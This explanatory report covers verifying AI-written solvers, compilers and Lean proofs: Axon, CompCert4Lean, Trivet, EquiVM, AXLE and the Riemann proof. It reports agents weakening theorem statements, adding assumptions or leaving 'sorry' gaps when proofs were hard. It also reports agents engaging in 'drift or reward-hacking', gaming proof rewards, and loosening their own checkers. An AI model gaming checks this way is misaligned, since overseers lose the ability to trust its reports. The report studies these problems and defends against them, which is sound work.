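For the adder, 16 million input pairs are only about one in a trillion of all possible pairs. An error in a rare rounding case could easily escape, especially since the agent keeps changing the design until it passes the same kind of test. Arnold and colleagues chose many of the inputs to cover known special cases, which helps catch errors they anticipated. An equivalence check might have shown whether the adder still matched the starting design. The two designs that were only simulated instead of checked for equivalence were both multipliers, the hardest kind of circuit for SAT-based checkers.

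### A solver written from scratch

SATLUTION's agents started with solvers that could already write proofs, and the rules required them to preserve this ability. In *LLM2SMT* (Janota and Olšák, 2026), an agent had to create that ability. The agent, run through Claude Code, wrote a complete SMT solver, and Janota and Olšák wrote none of the code. For the Boolean part, the agent used an existing SAT solver, CaDiCaL.

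The new solver handles only equalities and unknown functions, the same simple logic to which CVT reduced its comparisons of Signal and C code. It solved 7,468 benchmark problems in this logic, compared with 7,500 for z3.

The solver's first version could not process "and" and "or". A later bug allowed an expression to equal both true and false, so the solver sometimes reported a contradiction that was not in the formula. To find such errors, the agent wrote a program that generated random formulas and compared the new solver's answers with those of an established solver. When the new solver gave a wrong answer, the agent could usually correct the code by itself.

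Checking a "satisfiable" answer was easy. A script added the reported solution to the formula and ran another solver to confirm it. For "unsatisfiable" answers, Janota and Olšák wanted a proof that Lean could check, and getting one was probably the hardest part of the project.

One family of problems shows why. Each problem is a chain of conditions like this one:

(x = y and y = z) or (x = w and w = z)

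Whichever side is true, x equals z. A solver that doesn't notice this has to try both sides of every link, or 2^100 combinations for a chain of 100. After a single request, the agent found a good shortcut, which was to add to the formula the equalities that follow from both sides. But it could not turn this reasoning into a valid proof. It kept giving Lean's automatic prover steps that were too large, until the researchers wrote an example proof for it to follow.

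Even the final version produced few usable certificates. Lean confirmed 285 proofs, about 7 percent of the attempts. In 2,244 cases, its automatic prover failed on a step, and most of the other attempts ran out of time. The researchers found no incorrect proof, so these failures are inconclusive. Most of the solver's "unsatisfiable" answers still have no usable certificate, and users would have to rely on the solver's record in tests.

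The 285 confirmed proofs also depend on code that the agent wrote. The solver translates each problem into Lean and states the problem's conditions as *axioms*, which Lean accepts without proof. If the translation changed a condition, Lean could correctly confirm a contradiction that the original problem doesn't contain. A DRAT checker avoids this risk by reading the original formula.

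## Axon: a compiler written by an AI agent and checked by certificates

Claude Code, an AI agent, built the Axon compiler from scratch in 34 days, writing both the program and its proofs in Lean. It also wrote the checker and a proof that the checker is sound, whereas people supplied the checks for the solver that SATLUTION's agents edited. Martin Rinard, who proposed credible compilation in 1999, supervised the work and describes it in *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler*.

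Axon translates a small language modeled on Fortran into instructions for ARM processors. Its programs can use numbers, truth values, one-dimensional arrays, if-statements and while-loops, but they can't define procedures. Compilation has five stages:

| Stage | Protection against errors |
|---|---|
| The parser reads the program text | None |
| Flattening splits nested expressions into simple instructions | Proof |
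| Nine optimizations rewrite these instructions | Certificates, checked in every compilation |
| Code generation produces ARM instructions | Proof |
| The printer writes the ARM instructions as text | None |

The two translation steps are simple enough to prove correct one language construct at a time. A compiler can skip an optimization if a checker rejects the result, but it can't skip a translation. With both translations proved, the agent could also prove that Axon compiles every well-formed program, so Axon can't be correct only because it rejects everything.

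The checker has about 1,000 lines of code and more than 4,500 lines of proof. The optimizations total about 1,350 lines, half of which produce certificates. This arrangement helps when the optimizations change. For example, the agent once suggested a better rule for choosing which variables to move from registers to memory, which made some programs up to 1.85 times as fast. It wrote the code within minutes, and no proof had to change. Rinard did not read this or any other optimization code.

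### What a certificate contains

In the following example, x is a temporary variable that the compiler created, so only the final value of y matters. Two optimizations reduce the program to a single assignment:

```
Original          After constant         After removing
                  propagation            dead assignments
1: x := 3         1: x := 3              1: y := 4
2: y := x + 1     2: y := 4              2: halt
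3: halt           3: halt
```

Each optimization supplies its own certificate. The one for constant propagation contains:

- invariants, which are facts about one program at a particular instruction (before instruction 2 of the original, x = 3);
- relations between the two programs at matched instructions (before instruction 3, y has the same value in both);
- transitions, which match each step of the new program with a path through the old one (here, each step matches the step with the same number).

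The checker first confirms the invariant that x = 3 before instruction 2, which holds because instruction 1 sets x to 3. It then works out what instruction 2 does in each program. The original sets y to x + 1, which the checker simplifies to 4 using the invariant. The new program also sets y to 4, so the relation holds. If a faulty optimizer had written y := 5, the checker would have rejected the certificate.

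The second optimization removes x := 3 because no later instruction reads x. In its certificate, the new program's single step from instruction 1 to 2 matches the previous program's two-step path from 1 to 2 to 3. Both end with y = 4. The relation doesn't include x, since the new program never sets it. If the programmer had declared x, its final value would matter, and the checker would reject a certificate that left x out.

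The checker tests 31 conditions, according to *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*. For example, the new program must not introduce a division by zero or an array access out of bounds. The compiler also compares the original program in the certificate with the one it gave the optimizer. Without this comparison, the optimizer could submit a valid certificate about a different program.

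### What happens on rejection

If the checker rejects a certificate, Axon discards the result and gives the unchanged program to the next optimization. This makes it safe to use an optimization that is sometimes wrong. For example, an early version of one optimization moved constant assignments out of loops, assuming that a variable set to a constant anywhere in a loop kept that value throughout. This is false if the loop assigns the variable two different constants. The checker rejected the result for such loops and accepted it for the others, where the assumption was true.

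On the 24 Livermore benchmarks, a set of short numerical programs, Axon's optimizations made the compiled code about five times as fast on average, but it was still 2.18 times slower than code from a standard Fortran compiler with optimization. Axon's approach also makes compilation slower. The slowest benchmark to compile took Axon 103 seconds with optimizations and about one second without them, while the Fortran compiler took 0.14 seconds. Checking took up roughly 90 percent or more of the optimization time for simple passes, but less than 2 percent for register allocation, the most complex pass.

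### The effort of checking and proving

Rinard's estimate that proofs take about ten times the effort of checks comes from three optimizations that the agent wrote for Axon, each in both versions. The second optimization extended the first. Active time is the time the agent spent thinking or interacting with its supervisor:

| Optimization | With certificates | With a proof | Ratio | New lines of proof in the proved version |
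|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing unreachable code | 18 min | 5 h 58 min | 19.9 | 4,348 |
| The same, plus dead assignments | 1 h 5 min | 8 h 11 min | 7.6 | 8,158 |
| Constant propagation | 1 h 10 min | 9 h 40 min | 8.3 | 6,131 |

The ratios leave out work on the checker, which initially rejected some correct certificates, for example when both branches of a conditional jump led to the next instruction. Extending the checker and its proof took the agent almost four hours. With these updates included, the proved versions required 3.5 to 4.3 times the effort. Rinard considers the updates shared infrastructure because later optimizations benefit from them too. The more optimizations a team plans, the closer its ratio should therefore be to the higher ones, which exclude the updates.

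Neither set of ratios includes the work of building the original checker. However, the checker's proof is only slightly longer than the proof for removing unreachable code, the simplest of the three optimizations. By the second optimization, the checker would have saved at least as many lines of proof as it required.

The proved optimizations also ran more slowly. To make proofs easier, the agent chose simple lists over faster data structures and scanned the whole program repeatedly instead of revisiting only the affected parts. On the largest benchmark, proved constant propagation took 4.1 seconds, while the version with certificates took 0.43 seconds, including 0.40 for checking. On the smallest benchmarks, though, the proved version was faster because it needed no check. Rinard suggests combining several simple optimizations under one certificate, so that the compiler runs the check only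 once.

The agent also restricted the proved optimizations. At first, it replaced unreachable instructions with "halt" instead of deleting them. When removing dead assignments, it handled only three of nine kinds and counted an assignment as dead only if the program never read the variable anywhere. Rinard had it remove these restrictions, which took several more sessions. The correctness theorem could not have revealed them, because an optimizer that changes nothing is also correct.

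These measurements come from one researcher supervising one agent on one compiler for a small language. The agent wrote the versions with certificates first, which may have made the proved versions easier. Rinard expects the exact ratios to change as agents improve but thinks checking will still take less effort than proof, especially for harder optimizations such as register allocation.

Even so, agents have made proofs much faster to produce. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a 7,800-line compiler proof that an agent produced in about 96 hours, while a comparable one had taken several months by hand. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) reports that ten agents built Radix, a small language with five proved optimizations, in a weekend. Unlike Axon, Radix runs programs in an interpreter and does not produce machine code.

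*Program Analysis with Prophecy and History Variables in the Nexis Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes Rinard's next compiler, which uses proofs instead of certificates for all its optimizations. These include lazy code motion, which moves computations so that the program repeats them less often, and which Rinard had earlier named as particularly hard to verify. The agent also proved that the result is optimal in a precise sense, which a correctness check alone would not establish. Nexis's core language is even simpler than Axon's, with integers but no arrays or floating-point numbers, and its parser and printer are still unproved.

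### Testing the machine model against a processor

Axon's correctness theorems depend on its machine model, a description in Lean of what each ARM instruction does. The agent also wrote this model, in about 500 lines. If the model is wrong, Lean can accept a proof that the compiled program is correct even though the program behaves differently on a real processor.

Levine (2026), in *Paper*, a post to the newsgroup comp.compilers, found it "a wee bit aggressive" to claim that AI-written proofs made testing unnecessary. Rinard's own claim was narrower. He noted in his Axon paper that tests can find bugs in unproved code and wrong assumptions about the machine. One test had already found that Axon was storing program values in the register x18, which macOS reserves for its own use. A proof could easily have missed this because the machine model describes the processor and not the operating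 system. The agent added a check that forbids the register.

In July 2026, Rinard reported systematic tests in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*. A script generated random sequences of 6 to 32 ARM instructions, used the machine model to calculate each sequence's result, and ran the printed version on an Apple processor. Of the first 8,200 sequences, 6,760 (82 percent) exposed a fault in the model or the printer.

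The 82 percent failure rate applies to the test's instruction sequences, not to programs compiled by Axon. The test bypassed the compiler and chose instructions at random, with registers and numbers that Axon might never use together. The failures also include sequences that the assembler rejected or that crashed the model, and neither problem silently produces a wrong program. A long sequence also has many chances to hit the same fault. If one random instruction in twelve triggered it, about 81 percent of 19-instruction sequences would hit it at least once.

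The agent made five repairs, which fixed every fault the test had found, and the next 4,600 sequences revealed no more. In a separate test of the parser, all 13.77 million random programs initially failed. Another printing routine, which writes source programs as text, declared variables in a form the parser didn't accept. Four small repairs fixed the failures.

Several of the five faults were in the printer. For some instructions, it always wrote w0 instead of the specified register, so a conditional jump that should have tested another register tested w0. This would affect a compiled program only if Axon used a register other than w0 for that instruction. In the model, shifts by more than 63 places gave the wrong result or caused a crash, whereas the processor shifts by the remainder after dividing the shift amount by 64.

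The most serious error in the model concerned comparisons of floating-point numbers. A processor stores such a number as 64 bits, with the sign in the first bit and the size in the rest. The model compared these bits as if they were signed integers. This works for positive numbers but reverses the order of negative ones:

| Number | Stored bits, in hexadecimal | Order as signed integers |
|---|---|---|
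| -1.0 | BFF0000000000000 | Smaller |
| -2.0 | C000000000000000 | Larger |

The model therefore treated -2.0 as greater than -1.0. It also wrongly treated 0 and -0 as different and mishandled the special value "not a number". Lean's proofs did not reveal the error, because Axon relies on axioms to connect floating-point operations in the source language with those in the machine model. The repair changed the model, the printer, one of these axioms and 24 lines of proof.

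A real processor compares negative numbers correctly, so this mistake did not necessarily make compiled programs give wrong results. But the proof was about a machine that does not exist, and it would have protected Axon's users less if the agent had later written an optimization that relied on the model's reversed order.

Rinard had already disclosed another mismatch, which none of the five repairs addressed. ARM processors can multiply and add in one instruction, rounding only at the end, but Axon's model rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition. Suppose a machine keeps two significant digits and computes 1.1 × 1.1 - 1.2. The product is 1.21. Rounding it to 1.2 first gives 0, while rounding only at the end gives 0.01. One of Axon's optimizations replaces a separate multiplication and addition with the combined instruction. The checker treats the two versions as identical,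 so it accepts the change even when the processor would give a slightly different answer.

### Repairing what the checker rejected

The same campaign looked for rejected certificates. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* reports that, in the main part of the campaign, the script compiled 4,800 random programs and found rejections with 27 combinations of optimization and failed condition. Agents resolved all of them with 13 repairs, which cost about $141 in model use in total.

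Seven of the repairs were to the checker, which had been too strict. When simplifying a sum of two products, such as a*b + c*d, it kept swapping the products, so two copies of the same sum could end up in opposite orders and look different. It also required evidence about the number being divided, although only the divisor can cause a division by zero. The largest repair made the checker ignore instructions that a program can never reach.

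The other six repairs changed the optimizations. In most cases, the optimization had transformed the program correctly but supplied a wrong certificate. The register allocator, however, had produced wrong code. It had put a variable that the program assigned but never read in a register that held a value the program still needed, so the assignment would have overwritten that value. The checker rejected the result, so the error could not reach a compiled program.

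Making a checker less strict can be dangerous, especially when an agent does it to get its own output accepted. In the ABC project, the agents might have damaged the checker without anyone noticing. In Axon, the agent also had to repair the soundness proof each time it changed the checker, and Lean would reject the proof if the new checker could accept a wrong optimization. This protection holds only if the theorem's meaning stays the same.

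Some repairs removed a rejection without making programs faster. In one case of moving constants out of loops, the agent could have produced a better certificate, but it made the optimizer skip the change instead. The compiled program was the same as when the checker rejected the change. Rinard considers this a reasonable engineering decision and found no sign that the agent had tailored its repairs to the tests. Two more rounds of testing, with 9,156 programs generated in other ways, led to only one more repair.

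### What a supervisor still has to read

*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* reports that when a proof was difficult, the agent often tried to avoid it by weakening the theorem's conclusion, adding assumptions, or leaving part of the proof unfinished and arguing that this was acceptable. For example, suppose the goal is to prove that a compiled program gives the right result for every input. An agent could make the theorem easier to prove by assuming that the program contains no loops. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the theorem would no longer cover most programs.

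Unfinished proofs are easy to find automatically. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) explains that an agent marks a gap with the word "sorry", which tells Lean to treat that part as proved. A script can reject any proof that depends on this marker or on an unapproved axiom. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a system that rejects both and prevents the agent from changing the start of the file, which contains the theorem statement. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) requires the statement to stay identical byte for byte and permits only Lean's three standard axioms. Axon adds its own axioms about floating-point numbers, so someone has to judge whether each is true.

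Fixing the statement in advance helps only if the statement is right. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which agents translated the verified core of CompCert from Rocq into Lean in about six weeks. Rinard was one of the researchers. The result is a compiler for C, a much larger language than Axon's. As in the original CompCert, the register allocator is unproved, and a verified checker tests each of its results.

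The agents translated the definitions and theorem statements before most of the proofs. A first review then found that 1,091 statements had become "True", which is trivial to prove and unrelated to the compiler. The build had not exposed this because its main file imported none of the translated parts, so Lean had compiled only that file. Compiling the translated parts would not have exposed it either, because "True" is a valid statement.

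The opposite mistake, making a statement too strong, is easier to notice. One theorem about floating-point numbers lost two of its assumptions in translation, which made it false. When the agents could not prove it, they found a counterexample and restored the assumptions. A statement that is too weak doesn't make the proof fail, so someone has to compare it with what it was supposed to say. Wang and colleagues used other agents for most of this comparison, over eleven broad rounds of review. Reviewing and repairing the translation took about 59 percent of the recorded tokens, more than writing the proofs. The expert in charge then waived some of the planned final checks.

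They also compared the new compiler with the original on more than 18,000 programs. Both compilers produced identical intermediate code after each of nine stages, and the comparison detected every fault they deliberately introduced into these stages. This is good evidence that the agents translated the compiler's code correctly, but it does not test the theorem statements.

Axon's unproved parts are short enough for a person to read. The definition of the source language has about 200 lines, the machine model 500, the parser 650 and the printer 580. Together they make up about 5 percent of the project. A supervisor must also read the main theorem statements and the axioms. Rinard scanned the unproved parts and thought they looked "broadly plausibly correct", but did not audit them rigorously. Later tests found faults in the machine model, the parser and the printer that his quick reading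 had missed.

Tests on real hardware can supplement reading as a way to check a machine model. *LNSym*, another Lean model of ARM instructions, includes such tests, which run whenever someone builds it on an ARM machine. A project could also generate its model from ARM's official specification, as Berger and colleagues did for arm-tv.

The definition of a new source language can't be compared with any hardware, whereas the definition of an existing language can at least be tested against a compiler. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* describes Solidus, a planned compiler for Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains. Agents have written and proved its back half, and no person wrote or read any of the code. Solidity has no official formal definition, so the agents also wrote one, and Paradigm has invited the public to find cases where the definition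 differs from the existing compiler.

People still had to decide which changes to the specification were acceptable as the proof developed. Paradigm found that when agents made these decisions, the result tended to be "drift or reward-hacking", meaning that the agents changed the goal or satisfied its wording without doing what people wanted.

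## Proofs written by language models and checked by Lean

Axon's checker accepts certificates in one format, for one small language. Language models now write proofs well enough that researchers can instead ask for a new proof about each output and use a general proof checker to check it. Between July and November 2026, three groups described systems that do this for LLVM optimizations, C programs translated into Rust, and programs on the Ethereum blockchain.

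### How the kernel separates search from checking

Lean stores a proof as an object that its *kernel*, a comparatively small program, can check piece by piece. For example, a proof of "if p and q, then q and p" is a function that takes a proof of p and a proof of q and returns them in the opposite order. If the function returned them in the original order, the kernel would find a proof of p where a proof of q should be and reject the whole object.

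The rest of Lean helps authors find such proofs. It includes search programs and the *elaborator*, which fills in details that authors leave out. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) calls the elaborator "untrusted by design", because the kernel has to reject anything wrong that the elaborator builds. Nobody has to trust a language model that writes proofs either, provided the kernel is correct and the theorem states what was intended.

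An SMT solver combines search and checking in one program and searches with a fixed set of methods. A Lean proof can use induction, algebra or any other method its author thinks of.

### LLVM optimizations

Liao and colleagues built a system called Trivet, which takes a function before and after an optimization. An ordinary program writes the refinement theorem, divides its proof into cases, and completes some of them, such as those in which the source triggers undefined behavior. The language model fills in the rest. In parallel, the model proposes possible counterexamples, and Lean evaluates both versions of the function on them.

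Alive2 checks one integer width at a time, while a Trivet proof can cover every width at once. Trivet proved all 30 correct transformations of this kind. Trivet can also prove some loops correct for any number of iterations. In one example, the source computes n/a and then counts how many times it can subtract b from the result, while the target computes n/(a*b) directly. For n = 100, a = 3 and b = 4, the source subtracts 4 from 33 eight times, and the target rounds 100/12 down to 8.

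Write x for the number that remains and q for the subtractions so far. The model's proof uses this invariant, with every division rounded down:

q + x/b = n/(a*b)

At the start, q equals 0 and x equals n/a, so the equation holds. Each subtraction raises q by 1 and lowers x/b by 1. When x is smaller than b, x/b equals 0 and q is the answer. Alive2 would check only as many subtractions as its loop bound allows.

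Trivet settled 147 of 148 cases. Half of the 148 were correct and half were incorrect. In the remaining case, a faulty optimization replaced a loop that adds x to a total n times with the product x*n. If n is 0, the loop never uses x and returns 0, but x*n is poison when x is poison. The model used up its attempts without finding this input, so the result was inconclusive.

Proofs without loops took 11 minutes on average. Alive2 needed less than a second for each of the 15 easier correct cases of fixed width, so it makes sense to try the solver first. When the model had to write whole proofs without a prepared division into cases, it completed 47 of 60, at an average of $13.23 each. With the prepared cases, the same 47 cost $1.47 each.

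The theorem can be trusted only if Lean's description of LLVM instructions, which the researchers had to extend, and the program that translates each function into it are both correct. Trivet handles integers but not memory or floating-point numbers, and it supports only one simple form of loop. The researchers chose many of the 148 cases for their difficulty or adapted them from others, so the success rate does not apply to LLVM's optimizations in general.

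### Rust translations of C programs

*C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) describes R2C2, which uses the proof assistant Rocq instead of Lean. Companies want to move old C code to Rust because Rust prevents many memory errors, and language models can do the translation. But the existing formal definitions of C and Rust describe behavior in different terms, so R2C2 compiles both programs to LLVM IR and has an agent prove that the Rust version refines the C version.

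The C and Rust programs often store the same data differently. For example, in a function that copies an array, sorts the copy and looks for equal neighbors, C represents the copy by a pointer to its first element, while Rust uses a structure with a pointer, a length and a capacity. R2C2 treats both as representations of the same list. The proof starts with equal lists, follows both programs and shows that they return the same answer. Library functions such as "sort" are described in terms of lists, so the agent does not have to reason about their code.

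R2C2 proved 486 of 519 translations written by language models correct, found three wrong and left 30 undecided. Two earlier tools, one of them a bounded checker, had missed the three errors. The 486 proofs cover runs of any length, which a solver that unrolls loops a fixed number of times can't do.

Kim and colleagues do not have to trust the agent, but they rely on the formal model of LLVM IR, the descriptions of library functions, and the compilers that produce the IR. If Clang mistranslated the C program, R2C2 would compare the Rust program with the wrong reference. The programs came from an existing research benchmark, and the only real software tested was a small image-compression library.

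### Ethereum contracts

Ethereum runs programs called smart contracts, which often control large sums of money. A contract's bytecode can't change after deployment and can't exceed 24 KB, so a proof that takes many hours may still be worthwhile. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* describes EquiVM, in which agents have proved 35 production contracts correct in Lean.

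The reference is a specification in Stele, a language the researchers designed in which numbers have no size limit and every overflow check is explicit. They did not use the contract's source code as the reference because the same Solidity text can mean different things in different versions of the language. Before version 0.8, a sum that was too large wrapped around, and since then it has stopped the call with an error.

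An agent completes the Stele specification from a draft, runs it alongside the bytecode on the same inputs and corrects the differences. In two cases this stage exposed a known compiler bug. If the specification still differs from the bytecode, the proof normally fails. But if the agent copies a bug from the bytecode into the specification, the proof will succeed, so people who rely on the proof still have to read the specification.

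They can also prove further properties from it. For a token contract, the researchers proved that the total supply always equals the sum of all balances, and then transferred this result to the bytecode. The sum runs over every possible address, so a solver can't check it by listing the balances. The proofs also cover calls to other contracts whose code is unknown, but not event logs or the fees for running a contract.

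Nine of the contracts each took between 6 and 35 hours to prove. Agents proved four of these from the first prompt alone and needed a few human messages for the others. Repairing one proof after a change to the source took less than 2 hours, compared with 18 hours for the original proof.

| | Trivet | R2C2 | EquiVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact | Optimized LLVM code | Rust program | Ethereum bytecode |
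| Reference | Code before the optimization | C program | Specification completed by an agent |
| Settled | 147 of 148 | 489 of 519 | 35 contracts |
| Time for each | 11 minutes (proofs without loops) | 23 minutes | 6 to 35 hours (nine contracts) |
| Average model cost | $1.47 (proofs without loops) | $2.91 | Reported in tokens |

EquiVM's trusted base includes Lean's compiler as well as the kernel and the model of the Ethereum machine. The kernel runs out of stack space on some computations with large byte arrays, so the proofs use the command "native_decide", which compiles the computation, runs it outside the kernel and accepts the result as an axiom. An error in the compiler could therefore make a false result look proved.

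### Why a file that compiles is not enough

A Lean file can compile without proving the intended theorem. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloud service that checks Lean proofs for AI systems. Its strict check compares the proof with a separate file that states the intended theorem. It rejects proofs that alter the theorem, use "sorry" or nonstandard axioms, or contain code marked "unsafe", which can bypass the kernel.

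Under Lean's three standard axioms, statements that imply each other are equal, a proof may pick an element from any nonempty type, and equivalent objects become equal when a construction groups them together. The check also rejects "native_decide", so proofs that use it, like EquiVM's, would fail.

A proof can pass these tests and still be invalid. A Lean file can run programs while it compiles, and such a program can add a theorem to Lean's list of accepted results without sending it to the kernel. To catch this, a checker has to send every declaration through the kernel again, as the other tools, Comparator and SafeVerify, do. AXLE skips this step for speed, and on 1,000 real requests its median time was about a tenth of SafeVerify's and a hundredth of Comparator's.

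Xin and colleagues say that such invalid proofs are rare in AI-generated work. But developers also use AXLE in reinforcement learning, where a model earns a reward for each accepted proof. The researchers warn that accepting unfinished or altered theorems would teach the model to game the reward. Unchecked declarations could have the same effect, so developers would be wise to recheck at least a sample of rewarded proofs with a stricter tool.

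A Lean statement can also differ from the paper's theorem without any attempt to cheat. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. According to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, the code for about 38 of the 290 does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main results.

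### Checking the Riemann proof

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the code. Mathematicians could not review the proof as they would a normal paper.

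The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, states it roughly as follows:

for every complex number s: if zeta(s) = 0, s is not one of -2, -4, -6, ..., and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The Riemann hypothesis excludes the negative even numbers, which are known zeros of the zeta function. The condition s ≠ 1 is necessary because zeta is undefined at 1, but a Lean function must return a value for every input.

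Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described this statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof, so Claude did not write the statement its proof was checked against. Their project also proved Dirichlet's theorem about primes in arithmetic progressions, which would have been difficult if the underlying definitions were badly wrong.

Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists many of the individual checks:

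| Part | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem statement | Two tools compared it with a separate file that imports only Mathlib | Same statement |
| Definitions | Comparison of 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical byte for byte |
| Axioms | List of every axiom the main theorems use | Only the three standard ones |
| Kernel replay | Lean's kernel rechecked all 175,187 files | No rejections |
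| Other checkers | nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean | All accepted |

Several of these programs read an export of the proof, a data file of about 62 GB that contains no runnable code, so malicious code in the Lean files could not interfere with them. Older versions of con-leche and another checker, con-ron, stopped with an inconclusive result because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. A newer con-leche accepted the proof in just over three minutes. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the compilation, the axiom check, the kernel replay and the nanoda check on other computers.

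The checks were only partly independent of the generator. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, and Claude had also written con-leche. But Claude did not write nanoda or the official kernel, and both researchers published instructions that let anyone repeat the work. Dozens of people compiled the proof and obtained the same export.

A 76,000-line version followed on November 25, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it too. The kernel can check this shorter proof directly against the same theorem, so nobody had to compare it with the longer one.

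Lean's acceptance of a proof does not show why the theorem is true. Rubinstein also wrote a 265-page guide with the help of AI models. Its draft of November 22 reduces the hypothesis to 13 claims in classical terms but proves none of them outright.

### Errors in the kernel

People had found several errors in Lean's kernel during the summer before these checks. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you repeatedly halve even numbers and replace odd numbers n with 3n + 1, you always reach 1. Both Lean and a week-old version of nanoda accepted the false proof.

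It exploited different bugs in Lean's kernel and the old version of nanoda. Lean allows a data type to have a parameter that its contents never use. When one data type appeared inside the definition of another, the kernel could drop such a parameter without checking it, and so miss an invalid expression there. The old nanoda checked this position but failed to check a type name elsewhere. De Moura's team fixed the kernel bug within an hour of receiving a short example, and nanoda's bug had already been fixed.

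Patrick Hulin had used GPT-5.6 Sol to find another bug, which could be exploited only if a malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026). A researcher at OpenAI then used a specialized AI to find more bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five definite soundness bugs, including the first two. Two of the five could get a false proof past Comparator unless the user also ran an external checker.

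In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who created the proof assistant Isabelle, questions the value of external checkers. He knows of no case in which one caught an error that the main kernel had missed, and nanoda accepted the Collatz proof too. de Moura replies that fooling both programs took two separate bugs, and that nanoda caught all the mistakes found with OpenAI's help. Those mistakes turned up in deliberate searches for bugs, so they show that a second checker can help but not how often it does in ordinary use.

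A verified kernel gives stronger assurance. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, first tried a checker that justified each of its steps in set theory. This was too slow for a checker that runs constantly, so he turned to one with a single proof covering all its future decisions. Claude wrote this checker, con-leche, and proved it correct under his supervision.

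De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche is somewhat more efficient than the official kernel. The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also contain errors. To guard against them, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Current external checkers also cannot handle the billion-line libraries that some Lean users propose.

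A correct kernel also does not protect someone who trusts only what the editor displays. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) used a bug in Lean's string-slicing code to make the editor show check marks beside a nonsensical proof. The bug was outside the kernel, in the kind of code that `native_decide` relies on.

### What the statement means

Even a perfect kernel cannot check whether a theorem matches what people intended. Buzzard's post gives a short Lean statement that compiles and looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that a^n + b^n is not equal to c^n for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. The statement is false because 0 is a natural number in Lean, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

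This mistake would be discovered when nobody could prove the statement, as with the false theorem in the Lean translation of CompCert. But a theorem that is too weak could be proved without anyone noticing the problem.

Reading the statement may also mean reading thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code define the terms in its statement. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He considers the proof the best evidence that these definitions are right, since leaving out a group would make the theorem false. But the proof would not reveal a definition that made the theorem too weak.

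Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not follow the written proof it accompanied. If they are right, the Lean proof is not evidence that the written argument is correct. The Lean theorem is still proved if it is stated correctly, and Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, counts a Navier–Stokes result among the theorems that Lean and similar systems have verified.

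Mathematicians agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis means long before anyone wrote it in Lean. There is usually no such prior agreement about what a new program should do. If the specification's author forgets to require that only an account's owner can withdraw money, an agent can prove that a program that lets other people withdraw it meets the specification, and the kernel will accept the proof.

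## AI-written GPU kernels and parallel training programs

Some products of an AI development pipeline can be checked against an existing reference program. A *GPU kernel* is a small program that does one piece of a model's arithmetic, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. Engineers and AI agents often rewrite kernels to make them faster, and the reference is the simple, slow version. A parallel training program splits the training of one model over many GPUs, and its reference is the same program written for a single device. Both tasks resemble compilation because the new program should compute the same thing as the reference.

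### Why exact equivalence fails

A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant decimal digits. Near 10^8, neighboring numbers are 8 apart, so 10^8 + 1 rounds back to 10^8. The order of operations therefore changes the result:

(10^8 + 1) - 10^8 = 0

(10^8 - 10^8) + 1 = 1

A fast kernel divides a long sum among many threads, which reorders the additions. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, note that optimized kernels almost never match their reference bit for bit. A checker that required identical bits would reject nearly all of them. CVT's method of treating each operation as an unknown function would also fail, since it can't justify reordering a sum. Calculating the largest possible rounding difference doesn't help much either, because that difference is huge for contrived inputs.

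### Random inputs with a tolerance

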